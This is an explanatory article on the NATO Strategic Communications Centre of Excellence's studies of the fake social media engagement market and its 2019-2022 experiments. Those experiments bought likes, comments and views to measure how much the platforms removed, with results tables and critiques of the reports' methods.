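# The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence's Experiments in Buying Fake Social Media Engagement

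## The Centre and its 2018 study of the market for fake engagement

Fake engagement consists of likes, views, comments, shares and followers that are paid for rather than prompted by real interest in a post or account. The businesses that sell it, called providers, have customers including entertainers, companies and politicians. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE, or the Centre), a research body in Riga, mapped this trade in *The Black Market for Social Media Manipulation* (2018). Between 2019 and 2025 it ran six experiments in which researchers bought fake engagement on the large social media platforms and measured how much of it the platforms removed. The report on the sixth came out in January 2026.

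### The Centre and its research partners

The Centre is a NATO-accredited Centre of Excellence, which NATO (2024) defines as a body that one or more nations establish and sponsor to offer the alliance expertise, and that stands outside the NATO Command Structure. NATO StratCom COE began work in January 2014 with Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom as founding members. Its member nations staff and finance it. According to NATO StratCom COE's *About us* page, a Steering Committee with one vote per country and a Latvian chair approves its budget and programme of work. Nine more countries joined later, including the United States, and The Brussels Times' *Belgium joins NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga* reported that Belgium joined in 2026. The Centre does not speak for NATO, and its reports carry a disclaimer that they do not represent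 NATO's opinions or policies. In 2018 it added that the views were not the Centre's own either, although the title page names the Centre as author.

Outside companies did much of the fieldwork. Singularex, a social media analytics company in Kharkiv, Ukraine, carried out the research for the 2018 study and for the first experiment, which the Centre published as *Falling Behind*. Trementum Research ran the later experiments described in *Social Media Manipulation* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) and *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026). The cyber department of Ukraine's Security Service contributed to the 2024 report, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit and the company Cyabra contributed to the 2026 report.

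### Why people buy fake engagement

A follower count is a form of social proof, because people who know little about an account judge it by how many others already follow it. The Irish Times' *The numbers game* reported that follower counts help determine who hires entertainers and entrepreneurs, what fee they receive and how customers rate their business. It took its figures from Captiv8, a company that connects brands with influencers (popular users whom advertisers pay for promotion). An influencer with 100,000 followers might earn about €1,600 for one promotional tweet, and an influencer with a million followers about €16,000. An advertiser who looked only at the count could not tell whether the followers were real people.

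The best-known seller of the period was Devumi, an American company. The New York Times investigation *The Follower Factory* (Confessore, Dance and colleagues, 2018) estimated that Devumi held at least 3.5 million automated accounts, sold each of them many times, and had supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names, pictures or other personal details of real users, some of them minors. Devumi's customers included a retired American football star, a reporter at the news site Breitbart and a member of Twitter's own board, according to Axios' *Nearly 50 million fake Twitter accounts are being sold to real users* (2018). The Star's *New York settles with sellers of fake online followers, likes* (2019) reported that Devumi and its sister companies made about $15 million from roughly 250,000 sales between 2015 and 2017. The average sale was therefore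 about $60, which suggests that most orders were small.

Other customers buy engagement to influence the platform's recommendation algorithms. These use engagement to decide which posts to show, so bought likes may bring real viewers. Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues (2022), in *An analysis of fake social media engagement services*, found sellers who charged $0.25 apiece for Instagram likes from popular accounts, on the theory that the algorithm gives such likes extra weight. A thousand ordinary likes cost a median of $1.43. They also found sellers offering subscriptions to channels on the video site Twitch for $1.50. A subscription normally costs a viewer around $5, of which the streamer might receive $2, so streamers could profit by buying subscriptions to their own channels.

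Political customers buy the same goods. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research behind the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, said that buyers can use fake accounts to simulate grassroots support for a candidate or an idea, or to stir up controversy that algorithms then spread. In its own study, NATO StratCom COE named the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that American prosecutors indicted in 2018, as an early political user of techniques that others had developed to make money.

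### How the researchers studied the market

The Centre and Singularex wanted to know what someone could buy online to wage information warfare. They searched the open web and the dark web (sites that require special software such as the Tor browser) and compared offers for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. They also examined one popular automation software package in depth and interviewed one provider who managed whole campaigns.

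The report plots each price as a dot on a chart and does not state how many sellers the researchers surveyed, so readers can see the pattern of prices but cannot check it. The researchers also did not buy engagement and track whether platforms removed it. Their evidence mostly concerns what sellers offered in 2018 rather than what customers received.

### From software makers to buyers

The trade has several layers, and the typical customer deals only with the last. Software makers write programs that control many social media accounts at once. The Centre examined one such program, made by a company with about 20 developers, a public website with video tutorials, round-the-clock customer support and an official account at a Russian bank. The program could register accounts, collect data on other users, and follow, like and comment in bulk. One mode kept each account's behaviour within limits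 that looked credible to the platform. The researchers thought it likely that the developers had reverse-engineered the platforms' defences, though they offered no direct proof. The researchers also found two other software makers with products of similar quality and several smaller ones.

Besides the software makers, the market includes subcontractors. Some supply ready-made accounts, and others supply the phone numbers, internet connections and hosting that the accounts need. Providers combine these inputs into a service, and resellers sell it through ordinary online shops, where a customer with no technical knowledge can easily order a thousand followers.

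Other researchers found much the same structure. Grooten (2018), in *Uncovering the wholesale industry of social media fraud*, summarised work by Masarah Paquet-Clouston and Olivier Bilodeau of the security company GoSecure, who traced the chain from a botnet (a network of hijacked internet-connected devices) to bulk resellers. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues collected the daily listings of 58 reseller sites between March and August 2020 and counted about 61,000 distinct offers for 59 platforms. Many sites had copied service names and descriptions from one another, including the spelling mistakes, and changed only the price. The business is also unstable, as most of the 343 sites on the 2018 list the team started from had already closed or went offline within the first weeks.

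The Centre also found "likes exchanges", where users trade likes, and malicious programs that act through people's accounts without their permission. Freelancers, usually in developing countries, produce some of the engagement by hand, and some accept less than $1 an hour for the simplest tasks. According to *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2019), customers of one crowdwork site, microworkers.com, posted 7,426 campaigns for such work in one year, with about 1.86 million small tasks and a total budget of $208,466, or roughly 11 cents a task.

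### What sets the price of a fake account

Every layer of the trade depends on fake accounts, and the Centre found that their price depends on how hard it is to create them and keep them active on a given platform. Automatically registered accounts are the cheapest and least reliable. Accounts registered by hand cost more, as do hacked accounts, whose genuine history helps them get past the platform's safeguards. The owner of a hacked account may take it back, although some never manage to or never try.

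Verification by phone or e-mail raises the price of an account, because platforms are less likely to block verified accounts. Content also raises the price. Sellers offered four standard grades: empty, with a profile picture, with a picture and a few photos, and with photos and a range of posts. Some also made accounts to order that were nearly impossible to tell from real ones. Accounts on sale ranged from a few days to more than seven years old, and older ones cost more because they attract less suspicion.

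Later data support the link between difficulty and price. The University of Cambridge index tracked what sellers charged to verify a new account by text message in the year to July 2025. The average was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

The Centre sorted the services it found into three segments by price and quality.

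| Segment | Typical accounts | Who does the liking and commenting | How a customer finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Automatic registration, no verification, no picture or content | Bots | Any search engine |
| Middle | Mostly automatic registration, with verification and basic profile details | Mostly software, sometimes human operators working in bulk | With some experience of the market |
| High | At least a year old, with verification, real friends, content and unique pictures; often hacked | Real users, who write the comments by hand | Usually through a personal referral |

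High-segment customers could also choose the country, gender and age of the accounts. Low-end accounts have a high risk of being blocked, but they still have some value. Earlier research by the Centre had found that many simple Twitter bots survived long enough to publish more than 5,000 posts.

### An open market with erratic prices

Prices were higher on the dark web and few extra services were available there, mainly the hacking of a chosen person's account. The researchers had expected to find the most advanced services there. Sellers had no reason to hide, and they used traceable web addresses, took payment openly and bought advertisements on Google and Bing. Some of the Google advertisements promoted fake engagement for YouTube, which Google owns. Google's advertising policy now prohibits the sale of falsified social media endorsements. The shops have remained easy to find. Sergeeva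 (2025), in *Fake Likes, Real Risks*, reported an analysis of 881 of them that targeted customers in the European Union.

The Centre also found no market for advanced influence operations on the dark web. Its researchers could have missed sellers, because the same study describes a word-of-mouth market that outsiders cannot easily enter. They interviewed a campaign manager from that market, who said that clients were usually politicians or businesses and that a campaign combined fake accounts with ordinary advertising, blogs, planted news stories and approaches to journalists. According to the manager, the aim was coverage in conventional media, and likes were only a means to get it. The account is informative, but it is one seller's description of their own business.

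Nearly all the major software and infrastructure suppliers the researchers identified were Russian, including the three main software developers, and many worked openly from Russia. Singularex, a Ukrainian company, was well placed to find Russian suppliers and had reason to look for them, so the result may partly reflect where it searched. But the University of Cambridge team, working years later from different data, noted that the large vendors often use Russian and Chinese payment systems and that the grammar on many of their sites suggests Russian authors. Neither group showed that the Russian state runs these businesses. At least one retailer, Devumi, was American.

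Price was a poor guide to quality. More expensive services were generally better on YouTube, but across the market a bad service could cost as much as a good one, and providers charged widely different prices for equivalent goods. The Centre called the market "largely dysfunctional" and blamed limited sales channels, legal restrictions and buyers' lack of knowledge. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a far larger and better documented sample. For example, identical offers of Google Business reviews appeared on six sites at six different price levels. Their figures also fit the Centre's ranking of high-end services, in which comments cost the most and YouTube was more expensive than Instagram. The median price of a thousand comments was $42 on YouTube and $25 on Instagram. The two studies differ on Instagram likes, which tended to cost more than followers in 2018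 but less than a third as much by 2020.

Buyers also risked getting nothing for their money. The Centre warned that many of the services were fraudulent and that some sellers extorted their customers.

### Forbidden by the platforms, legal in most countries

The phrase "black market" is loose, because buying likes, comments or subscribers broke the platforms' terms of service but was legal in most countries in 2018. *A black market for upvotes and likes* defends the phrase on ethical grounds, since inflated numbers mislead users and put honest creators at a disadvantage.

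The law has since tightened in places. In January 2019 New York's attorney general reached a settlement with Devumi's owner, which The Star described as the first in America to treat the sale of fake engagement as illegal deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the United States consumer protection agency, followed with its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which prohibits selling and buying fake indicators of social media influence. The FTC limited this ban to buyers who knew, or should have known, that the numbers were fake and misrepresented their influence for commercial ends. Purchases for purely political ends therefore appear to fall outside it. Sergeeva found that the shops often still operate in a legal grey zone in Europe.

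### The question the study left open

The Centre concluded that manipulation remained "surprisingly cheap and easy" despite the voluntary commitments platforms had made in the European Union's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation. The study had better evidence that manipulation was cheap than that it was easy. To support its claim that customers could readily avoid detection, the Centre cited a blog post in which Instagram announced steps against fake activity. It also mentioned anecdotal evidence that the platforms' efforts had raised sellers' prices, which would suggest that those efforts had some effect. The researchers had not counted how many bought likes remained a week or a month after delivery, so the study could not show whether the platforms' defences were failing or whether most of the likes vanished too quickly for their low price to matter much. To find out how much the platforms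 caught, the Centre had to buy fake engagement itself, which it did in 2019.

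## The 2019 experiment on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube

The first experiment ran from May to August 2019. NATO StratCom COE's *Falling Behind*, by Sebastian Bay and Rolf Fredheim, describes how researchers spent €300 on about 54,000 items of fake engagement, or roughly half a euro cent apiece. Four weeks after purchase, about four in five items were still online. The researchers then reported 400 of the accounts that had delivered the engagement, and the platforms removed 18.

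### The commitments the platforms had made

Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* in October 2018, according to the European Commission. Facebook owned Instagram and Google owned YouTube, so the three companies ran all four platforms in the experiment. The code let each signatory choose the commitments that fitted its services. Two commitments directly concern fake engagement. One was to adopt clear policies on identity and the misuse of bots and enforce them within the EU, and the other was to publish rules on forbidden automation. Signatories also promised not to prohibit or discourage good-faith research into disinformation, and to publish a yearly account of their work that a third party could review.

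The Code sets no target for how many fake accounts or likes a platform should remove, so a company could cite a policy and a large number of removals without showing that either had much effect. Ahead of the European Parliament elections, the European Commission asked the three companies for monthly reports on fake accounts and bots, but these also came from the companies. The Centre designed its experiment as an outside check.

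### How the experiment worked

The researchers first created fake accounts and posted content from them. They then hired 16 providers (11 Russian, two German, one French, one Italian and one Polish) and ordered engagement on 105 posts. In total they bought 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers.

Most of the posts were on the researchers' own accounts, and a few were on European officials' verified accounts. The officials' posts were at least six months old and were apolitical messages such as New Year's greetings. Few real users were likely to react to such posts, so the researchers could attribute changes in the counts to their purchases. The bought comments were phrases like "Hello!" and "Thank you!".

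The researchers bought the engagement over six weeks in May and June. They recorded how quickly each order arrived and whether the quantity was right, then checked at intervals for a month how much remained. They identified 18,739 accounts that had delivered the engagement on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and another 471 on YouTube. For the reporting test, which began in July, they picked 100 of these accounts at random on each platform, reported them as fake, and counted how many had disappeared three weeks later.

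Providers often delivered more than the researchers had ordered, and at least one promised to top up the numbers every month if a platform removed some. *Falling Behind* does not explain how the researchers distinguished removals from top-ups, so a steady count may hide some removals.

The researchers judged the platforms on seven criteria.

| Criterion | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Blocking account creation | How hard it is to set up the fake accounts that providers need |
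| 2. Removing fake accounts | How long providers can go on using the accounts they have |
| 3. Removing fake engagement | How much bought engagement the platform finds, and how soon |
| 4. Removing the traces of fake accounts | Whether an account's likes and comments disappear along with the account |
| 5. Price | How expensive a large campaign would be |
| 6. Speed of delivery | Whether providers can deliver at once or have to resort to drip-feeding, which means delivering slowly to avoid detection |
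| 7. Response to reports | Whether the platform acts when a user points out a fake account |

Instagram illustrates why the fourth criterion matters. Its counters for likes and comments never fell during the experiment. When Instagram removed a fake account, the displayed total still included that account's like, so the researchers had to compare lists of users to find out what had been removed. Customers therefore kept the number of likes they had paid for even after Instagram blocked the accounts that supplied them.

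Price is the hardest of the seven to interpret. Stronger defences should raise prices, as the 2018 study found for fake accounts, and so should platform changes that force providers to rewrite their software. But strong demand raises prices too. YouTube was the most expensive platform for everything except comments. At the average prices quoted by five Russian providers, €10 bought 781 likes on YouTube and 4,000 on Instagram, the cheapest platform. Yet YouTube was the easiest place to create fake accounts and the slowest to remove them. The researchers did not know whether its prices reflected good defences or the popularity of YouTube manipulation. Manipulation on Twitter, which they ranked as the best defended platform, cost about the same as on Facebook.

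### How much fake engagement the platforms removed

| Measure | Twitter | YouTube | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own fake accounts suspended | 66% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Comments removed after four weeks | 1% | 11% | 0% | 3% |
| Likes removed after four weeks | 27% | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Followers removed after four weeks | 37% | 61% | no figure | 44% |
| Views removed after four weeks | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
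| Average removal per post after four weeks | 60% | 43% | 26% | 1% |
| Provider accounts removed after six weeks | 35% | 11% (proxy) | 21% | 14% |
| Reported accounts removed after three weeks | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Followers were the only kind of engagement that the platforms removed in large numbers. Comments and views mostly stayed, and only YouTube removed any views. Removal was also slow. The first drop usually came three to five days after purchase, when most of a post's audience would probably have seen it. Delivery was much faster. One Instagram order arrived in under five minutes, and Twitter was the only platform where orders took more than a day on average.

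Facebook and YouTube had nearly opposite weaknesses. Facebook suspended four out of five of the accounts that the researchers tried to run, though they got some back by writing to customer support. Several otherwise reliable providers also failed to deliver engagement on Facebook, but the platform rarely removed what did get through. YouTube suspended none of the researchers' accounts but removed more of the engagement after it was delivered.

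The researchers ranked Twitter first, YouTube second, Facebook third and Instagram last. The order of the first two depends on the method of averaging. YouTube removed a larger share of all four kinds of engagement than Twitter did, but Twitter had the higher average per post. An average per post gives a small order the same weight as a large one. If a platform removes 90 likes from an order of 100 and 200 from an order of 1,000, the average per post is 55%, but the platform has removed only 26% of the likes. A similar effect may explain why the researchers write that Twitter removed half of the likes and retweets on average, while their table gives 27% for likes.

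Twitter's 1% removal rate for comments is also doubtful, because the researchers wrote elsewhere that they could not measure comment removal on Twitter. Its "This tweet is unavailable" notice did not show why a comment had gone. For Instagram comments, the report gives a rate of 3% in one place and 5% in another. Neither discrepancy changes the overall finding that removal was low, but small differences between platforms deserve little weight.

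### How many fake accounts the platforms removed

Just before the reporting test, about six weeks after the first purchases, the researchers checked how many of the accounts they had identified were gone. The overall figure was 17%. It describes Instagram more than it describes the platforms together, as the arithmetic shows:

- Instagram: 14% of 14,330 accounts, or about 2,006
- Facebook: 21% of 2,427 accounts, or about 510
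- Twitter: 35% of 1,982 accounts, or about 694

That makes about 3,210 removals out of 18,739 accounts, or 17%. Instagram supplied 76% of the accounts, so its low removal rate lowers the overall figure. If the three platforms counted equally, the average would be 23%. The total excludes YouTube's 471 accounts, but including them would still give 17%. The researchers had no direct measure of account removals on YouTube, so they used the share of comments removed. This probably overstates YouTube's removal rate, because a comment can disappear while the account behind it stays. *Social Media Manipulation 2020* (Bay, Dek and colleagues, 2020), which reports the next experiment, gives 17% as the 2019 figure for Instagram and YouTube alone, which does not match these numbers.

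The figure of four in five engagements still online is also a total, so it depends on what the researchers chose to buy. Buying more followers or fewer views would have lowered it.

### The reporting test

Platforms may miss fake accounts that their users can spot, so the researchers also tested how the platforms responded to reports. They reported 100 accounts on each platform, all of which had delivered engagement the researchers had paid for. Within three weeks, the platforms removed 18 of the 400 accounts, or 4.5%. Facebook removed 12, Twitter and Instagram three each, and YouTube none. With only 100 accounts per platform, the difference between zero and three could easily be chance, but Facebook's higher count is more likely to reflect a real difference.

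The researchers did not track unreported accounts over the same three weeks for comparison, so it is unclear how much difference reporting made, and it may have made almost none. Twitter had already removed 35% of its accounts without prompting, then removed only 3% of the reported ones. Part of that drop is to be expected, since the accounts that survive the first weeks are probably the hardest to detect. Still, a user who reported a fake account in 2019 had little reason to expect the platform to remove it.

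### The commissioners' posts

The verified accounts belonged to members of the European Commission, including Margrethe Vestager, Věra Jourová and Jyrki Katainen. The New York Times (2019) reported that a Christmas greeting Vestager posted on Facebook had 144 likes before the experiment and gained 100 more within 30 minutes of the purchase. A significant share of the fake engagement on the commissioners' posts was still there in December, about 30 weeks later.

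The results were mixed on whether the platforms protected verified accounts better than ordinary ones. Facebook removed 27% of the likes on verified accounts and 5% on ordinary ones, and YouTube removed 23% and 1%. Twitter also removed more likes and retweets from verified posts, but it removed 37% of the comments on the researchers' own posts and only 1% of those on verified posts. There was no difference on Instagram. The researchers had expected verified accounts to be better protected, but concluded that they probably were not and called the differences random or insignificant. However, they published no statistical test and had too few verified posts to be sure.

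### Who else was using the accounts

Providers use the same accounts for many customers, so the researchers could look at what else the accounts had been doing. On Facebook, the accounts had engaged with 721 political pages and 52 government pages, including the official accounts of two presidents and the page of a European political party. Most of the political pages were outside the West. At least one of the accounts was a known pro-Kremlin bot.

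In the May 2020 issue of its bulletin *Robotrolling*, NATO StratCom COE looked more closely at the political pages. Of the 20 with the most engagement, 13 concerned Ukraine's 2019 presidential and parliamentary elections. The accounts had no consistent politics and often supported competing politicians at the same time. One had engaged with an Italian politician, a Ukrainian politician and the Liberal Democratic Party of Belarus. This pattern fits accounts for hire much better than a single political campaign, and it is a fairly simple sign for platforms to look for.

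None of this shows that the politicians bought the engagement. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook, Twitter And Google Are Still Failing To Tackle Manipulation* pointed out that it may have been bought by supporters, or by opponents who wanted to discredit the page's owner.

The researchers estimated that more than 90% of purchases were commercial, even though as many as four in five of the Facebook accounts had engaged with some political content. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of purchases and the second is a share of accounts. An account that delivered hundreds of likes for shops and one for a politician would be among the four in five. The 90% figure is a judgement, and the report contains no calculation to support it. The researchers could examine accounts properly only on Twitter. On Facebook they could see which pages an account had engaged with, on Instagram they checked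 a random sample by hand, and on YouTube they found no way to study the question.

Bershidsky (2019), in *Facebook Just Can't Seem to Beat the Russians*, concluded from the estimate that advertisers are the main victims. He also noted that the political effect of such methods is uncertain. One study of the Internet Research Agency had found no substantial change in the opinions of users who interacted with its accounts. The Centre's experiment measured whether fake engagement stays online, not whether it persuades anyone.

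### The platforms' own figures and their replies

By contrast, the companies reported large-scale enforcement to the European Commission. Facebook had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, Twitter had challenged almost 77 million suspicious accounts, and Google had removed 3.39 million YouTube channels. According to Agence Europe's *EU resists disinformation campaigns despite increasing Russian manipulation*, the Commission asked the platforms to explain better how these removals had limited the spread of disinformation.

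*Falling Behind* offers an explanation for the gap. If a provider fails many times before creating a fake account that works, the platform records many blocked accounts, but the provider still has the one it needs. TechSpot's *Facebook removed a staggering 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter* had quoted Facebook's vice-president of analytics, Alex Schultz, making a similar point. He warned that the total was "very skewed by simplistic attacks", in which Facebook removes huge batches of accounts as soon as someone creates them. The number of fake accounts that get through is a better guide. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Removed 2 Billion Fake Accounts* reported that Facebook had raised its estimate of the fake share of active accounts from between 3% and 4% to 5%, or about 119 million of its 2.38 billion monthly users.

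None of the companies' replies quoted in the press disputed the Centre's measurements. In AP's *NATO researchers*, Facebook called fake engagement a challenge for the whole industry and said it was making "massive investments" against it. YouTube said it worked to keep spam views below 1% of all views. This may well be true, but it doesn't contradict the experiment's result, because YouTube was describing fake views as a share of all views and the researchers had measured how many bought views survive. Twitter's head of site integrity, Yoel Roth, said in The Hill's *NATO researchers find social media companies failing to stop fake accounts* that the company was encouraged by the report's recognition of its work.

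### Whether harmless posts are a fair test

A hundred extra likes on an old Christmas greeting mislead hardly anyone, so platforms might reasonably focus on more important posts. If they do, the experiment would understate how well they protect real political debate. Readers of current posts may also notice and report fake comments.

The researchers had chosen quiet posts partly to keep such readers out, because they wanted to test the platforms' own detection. Their main answer to the objection is that the accounts that liked the greetings also worked for other customers, some of them political, and most stayed active throughout the experiment. Any extra protection the platforms gave more important posts did not lead them to remove most of these accounts. Bay and colleagues added that Facebook's rules prohibit inauthentic behaviour whatever the content. The reporting test also weakens the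 point about alert readers, since reports led to so few removals.

This answer is convincing for accounts but less so for engagement. The researchers did not measure whether likes on other customers' posts disappeared faster than likes on their own posts. They also could not see whether a platform left a fake like in place but ignored it when deciding which posts to recommend. The low removal of engagement may therefore exaggerate what a political customer would have got for the money.

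Bay and colleagues argued that a more realistic test, buying engagement on live political posts, would interfere with genuine discussion and be unethical. For the 2020 experiment, they watched their posts for signs of real users, limited spending to €300 to avoid supporting the providers more than necessary, and obtained consent from the two US senators whose accounts they used. The 2019 report does not mention similar consent from the commissioners.

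### What the Centre recommended

The Centre concluded that "self-regulation is not working". The experiment supports this insofar as the defences let most purchases through, even though the companies had promised to be especially vigilant during that period. It could not show whether the Code had helped, because nobody had made the same measurements before the companies signed it.

The report makes four main recommendations. The first is a common reporting standard that would require platforms to disclose how many fake accounts they block, which kinds get through, and what those accounts do. The second is independent and well-funded oversight. The third is greater transparency, and the researchers observed that the companies could run the same experiment on themselves with far better data. These three follow fairly directly from the gap between the platforms' totals and what €300 could buy.

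The fourth recommendation is to regulate the sellers. Bay told The New York Times that people spend much time on how to regulate social media companies and little on the manipulation industry. The experiment gave some reason to think that pressure on a few suppliers would affect many sellers. On Twitter, the researchers found many accounts that worked for five or more sellers, and the European sellers often resold Russian services. But European lawmakers have little power over suppliers in Russia, so the researchers also called for action by the businesses that sellers depend on, including payment services, internet providers and the phone companies whose SIM cards the sellers use to verify accounts.

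## The experiments of 2020 to 2022

The Centre repeated the experiment in the autumn of 2020, 2021 and 2022 and never spent more than €300. The share of bought engagement still online after four weeks was 98% in 2020, 96% in 2021 and 93% in 2022. These figures mostly reflect how many cheap video views the researchers bought each year, so the decline doesn't show that platforms got better at removing fake engagement. Excluding views, the share was lowest in 2020, at just over 80%.

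### A new design in 2020

In 2019 the researchers had hired 16 providers of mixed quality, so an order could fail either because the platform defended itself well or because the seller was bad. For 2020, Bay and colleagues chose three reliable Russian providers and monitored them to encourage their best work. The three claimed to have completed more than 17 million orders, and one said it had 27 employees and over 190,000 regular customers. The researchers also cut the number of posts from 105 to 39, placed larger orders, and added the Chinese-owned video platform TikTok.

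The Centre kept six of the seven criteria from 2019. It replaced the other, whether a platform removes the traces of fake accounts, because that had become too difficult to assess. The new criterion is transparency, meaning how much a company publishes about its enforcement, and a company can do well on it without removing any fake likes.

The research team rated each platform by joint judgement and ranked Twitter first, followed by Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. The measurements are a better guide than this ranking, because the report gives no formula for turning them into ratings. It also describes YouTube as still the least effective of the four older platforms, although the 2019 report had ranked it second.

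### How views shape the headline figure

In 2020 the researchers received 337,768 items of fake engagement, and more than 98% were still online four weeks later. But 323,202 of the items were views, which cost about a tenth as much as likes and which only YouTube removed. The other 14,566 were likes, comments and shares, and just over 80% of these remained. The platforms had removed fewer than 3,000 of them, less than 1% of everything the researchers had bought.

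Instagram alone received 250,000 views within an hour. At the average price in the report, these would have cost about €28, so less than a tenth of the budget could buy about three quarters of the year's engagement.

The share of purchased engagement that stayed online rose from about 80% in 2019 to 98% in 2020, partly because views made up more of the purchases. The rise therefore does not show that platforms' defences collapsed. If views had made up 37% of purchases in 2020, as they did in 2019, the 2020 survival rates would have given an overall figure of about 87%. The 2020 totals also include no followers, which platforms had removed most often in 2019.

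*Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* (Bay, Fredheim and colleagues, 2022) and *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) describe the next two experiments, which have the same problem.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | €300 | €279 | €168 |
| Posts | 39 | 46 | 44 |
| Providers | 3 Russian | 3 Russian | 3 Russian, 1 Indian, 1 Nigerian |
| Items of engagement | 337,768 | 114,061 | 27,309 |
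| Views as a share of all items | 96% | 82% | 58% |
| Still online after four weeks | over 98% | over 96% | over 93% |
| Still online, without views | over 80% | over 86% | at least 83% |

The 2022 report gives no figure that excludes views. The 83% in the table is calculated from the report's other numbers and assumes that the platforms removed no views. If they removed some, the true share is higher.

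The 2021 report itself misapplies its headline figure of 96% when it states that a customer who bought 1,000 likes could expect 960 to remain after a month. That figure is the rate for all engagement, most of which was views. At the rate without views, the customer could expect about 860. An earlier version, Bay and Fredheim's *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* (2022), gives 920 likes and 92% in the same passage. The 92% is close to the simple average of the six platforms' rates, which weights each platform equally regardless of how much the researchers bought there.

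### How long fake accounts last

The half-life of fake accounts is the time it takes for half of the accounts that delivered the engagement to disappear. The reports give these half-lives in days:

| Platform | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 68 | 41 | 25 |
| Facebook | 124 | 147 | 437 |
| Instagram | 193 | 165 | 251 |
| TikTok | no figure | no figure | 999 |
| VKontakte | not tested | not tested | 16 |
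| YouTube | no figure | no figure | no removals |

Most of these periods are longer than the experiments, so they are projections. They fit a model in which the same fraction of the remaining accounts disappears every day:

share of accounts left after *t* days = 0.5^(*t* / half-life)

Twitter removed 35% of the accounts within six weeks in 2019. This matches a half-life of 68 days, which would leave 0.5^(42/68), or 65%, of the accounts after six weeks. With a half-life of 147 days, Facebook would remove about 12% of the accounts in four weeks. The model assumes that removal continues at a steady pace, but on VKontakte most removals came early. If removal also slows down on other platforms, their real half-lives are longer than projected.

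Twitter's improvement is the clearest result. Facebook's record is less clear because the two reports disagree about its half-life in 2020. The 2021 report gives it as 647 days, which makes the 2021 figure of 437 days look like an improvement. The 2020 report gives it as 147 days, and only that number is consistent with the report's average of 118 days for the three platforms. Facebook therefore almost certainly got worse in 2021. Bay and colleagues cautioned that their samples were small, but considered them large enough to show that Facebook had not improved in 2020.

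### Signs that selling had become harder

In 2020, providers could no longer easily sell automated comments on Facebook and had to pay people to write them. This method is harder to detect, but slower and harder to expand. Facebook had also begun to ask some new users for a video of themselves, and sellers of fake accounts responded with long tutorials on how to avoid being blocked.

Facebook began removing fake likes after about five days. The number removed peaked after two weeks, when the providers replaced them, so a count taken only at the end would miss many of the removals. Twitter reacted faster: when likes arrived all at once, it removed 80% of them within a day and nearly all within two days. Providers got around this by delivering likes gradually (drip-feeding). Twitter still blocked up to 80% of these, but the rest remained after four weeks.

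YouTube removed only three of 380 comments. It removed about 10% of the views after three to four weeks and 50% after eight weeks, so the four-week check missed most of the view removals. The providers needed four weeks to deliver 10,000 views on YouTube. TikTok removed none of the engagement and none of the researchers' own fake accounts.

Across all platforms, providers delivered about 60% of the engagement within 24 hours, whereas in 2019 they had completed most orders within an hour. This slowdown matters most to anyone trying to influence an ongoing discussion.

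### What the engagement cost

To compare prices, the researchers used a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. In 2020 its average price at five Russian providers was €11.12 on YouTube, €10.44 on Twitter, €8.41 on Facebook, €2.73 on TikTok and €1.24 on Instagram.

The price of the basket depends mainly on the price of comments. Facebook comments sold at 130 for €10, so 100 of them accounted for about €7.70 of the €8.41. A platform could therefore raise the price of its basket considerably by stopping automated comments, but removing every fake view would hardly change it.

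Prices provided little evidence that the platforms were curbing fake engagement. The basket cost about 20% more in 2020 than in 2018, mainly because comments became more expensive, while likes stayed at the same price or became cheaper. In 2021 the price doubled on TikTok and fell slightly on the other platforms. The 2021 report calls Twitter the most expensive platform for the third year in a row, which contradicts the 2020 prices. The researchers' switch from the mean price at five providers to the median at six may explain the discrepancy.

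By 2022 Facebook had become the most expensive platform, and the YouTube basket cost about a third of its 2018 price. The conclusions of the 2022 report describe this price drop as true of manipulation in general, but its price section says prices had stayed roughly the same over the years.

### The 2020 reporting test

The researchers reported 499 of the accounts that had delivered the purchased engagement, about 100 on each platform. After five days, the platforms had removed 17: nine on Facebook, seven on Twitter and one on Instagram. Whenever a platform explained its decision, it said the account had not broken its rules.

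After three weeks the total had risen to 30, and Twitter had suspended another eight accounts. Bay and colleagues suspected that the later removals would have happened without any reports. Twitter's half-life of 41 days supports this, since about 30% of its fake accounts would disappear in three weeks anyway, and it removed or suspended only 20% of the reported ones. Facebook may have reacted to the reports, because it removed nine accounts in five days, when about two would be expected from its half-life.

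### The senators' posts

The Centre also tested whether politicians' accounts had extra protection in the week before the US presidential election of November 2020. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, agreed to let the researchers buy engagement on one old post each on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. The researchers chose apolitical posts that no longer attracted any reactions.

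For each post they ordered 1,000 likes and 50 comments, plus 50 shares on Facebook and 50 retweets on Twitter. The two posts on each platform together received:

| Platform | Price | Likes | Comments | Shares or retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | $7.30 | 1,803 | 103 | none ordered |
| Facebook | $26.30 | 2,205 | 40 | 110 |
| Twitter | $28.40 | 220 | 75 | 95 |

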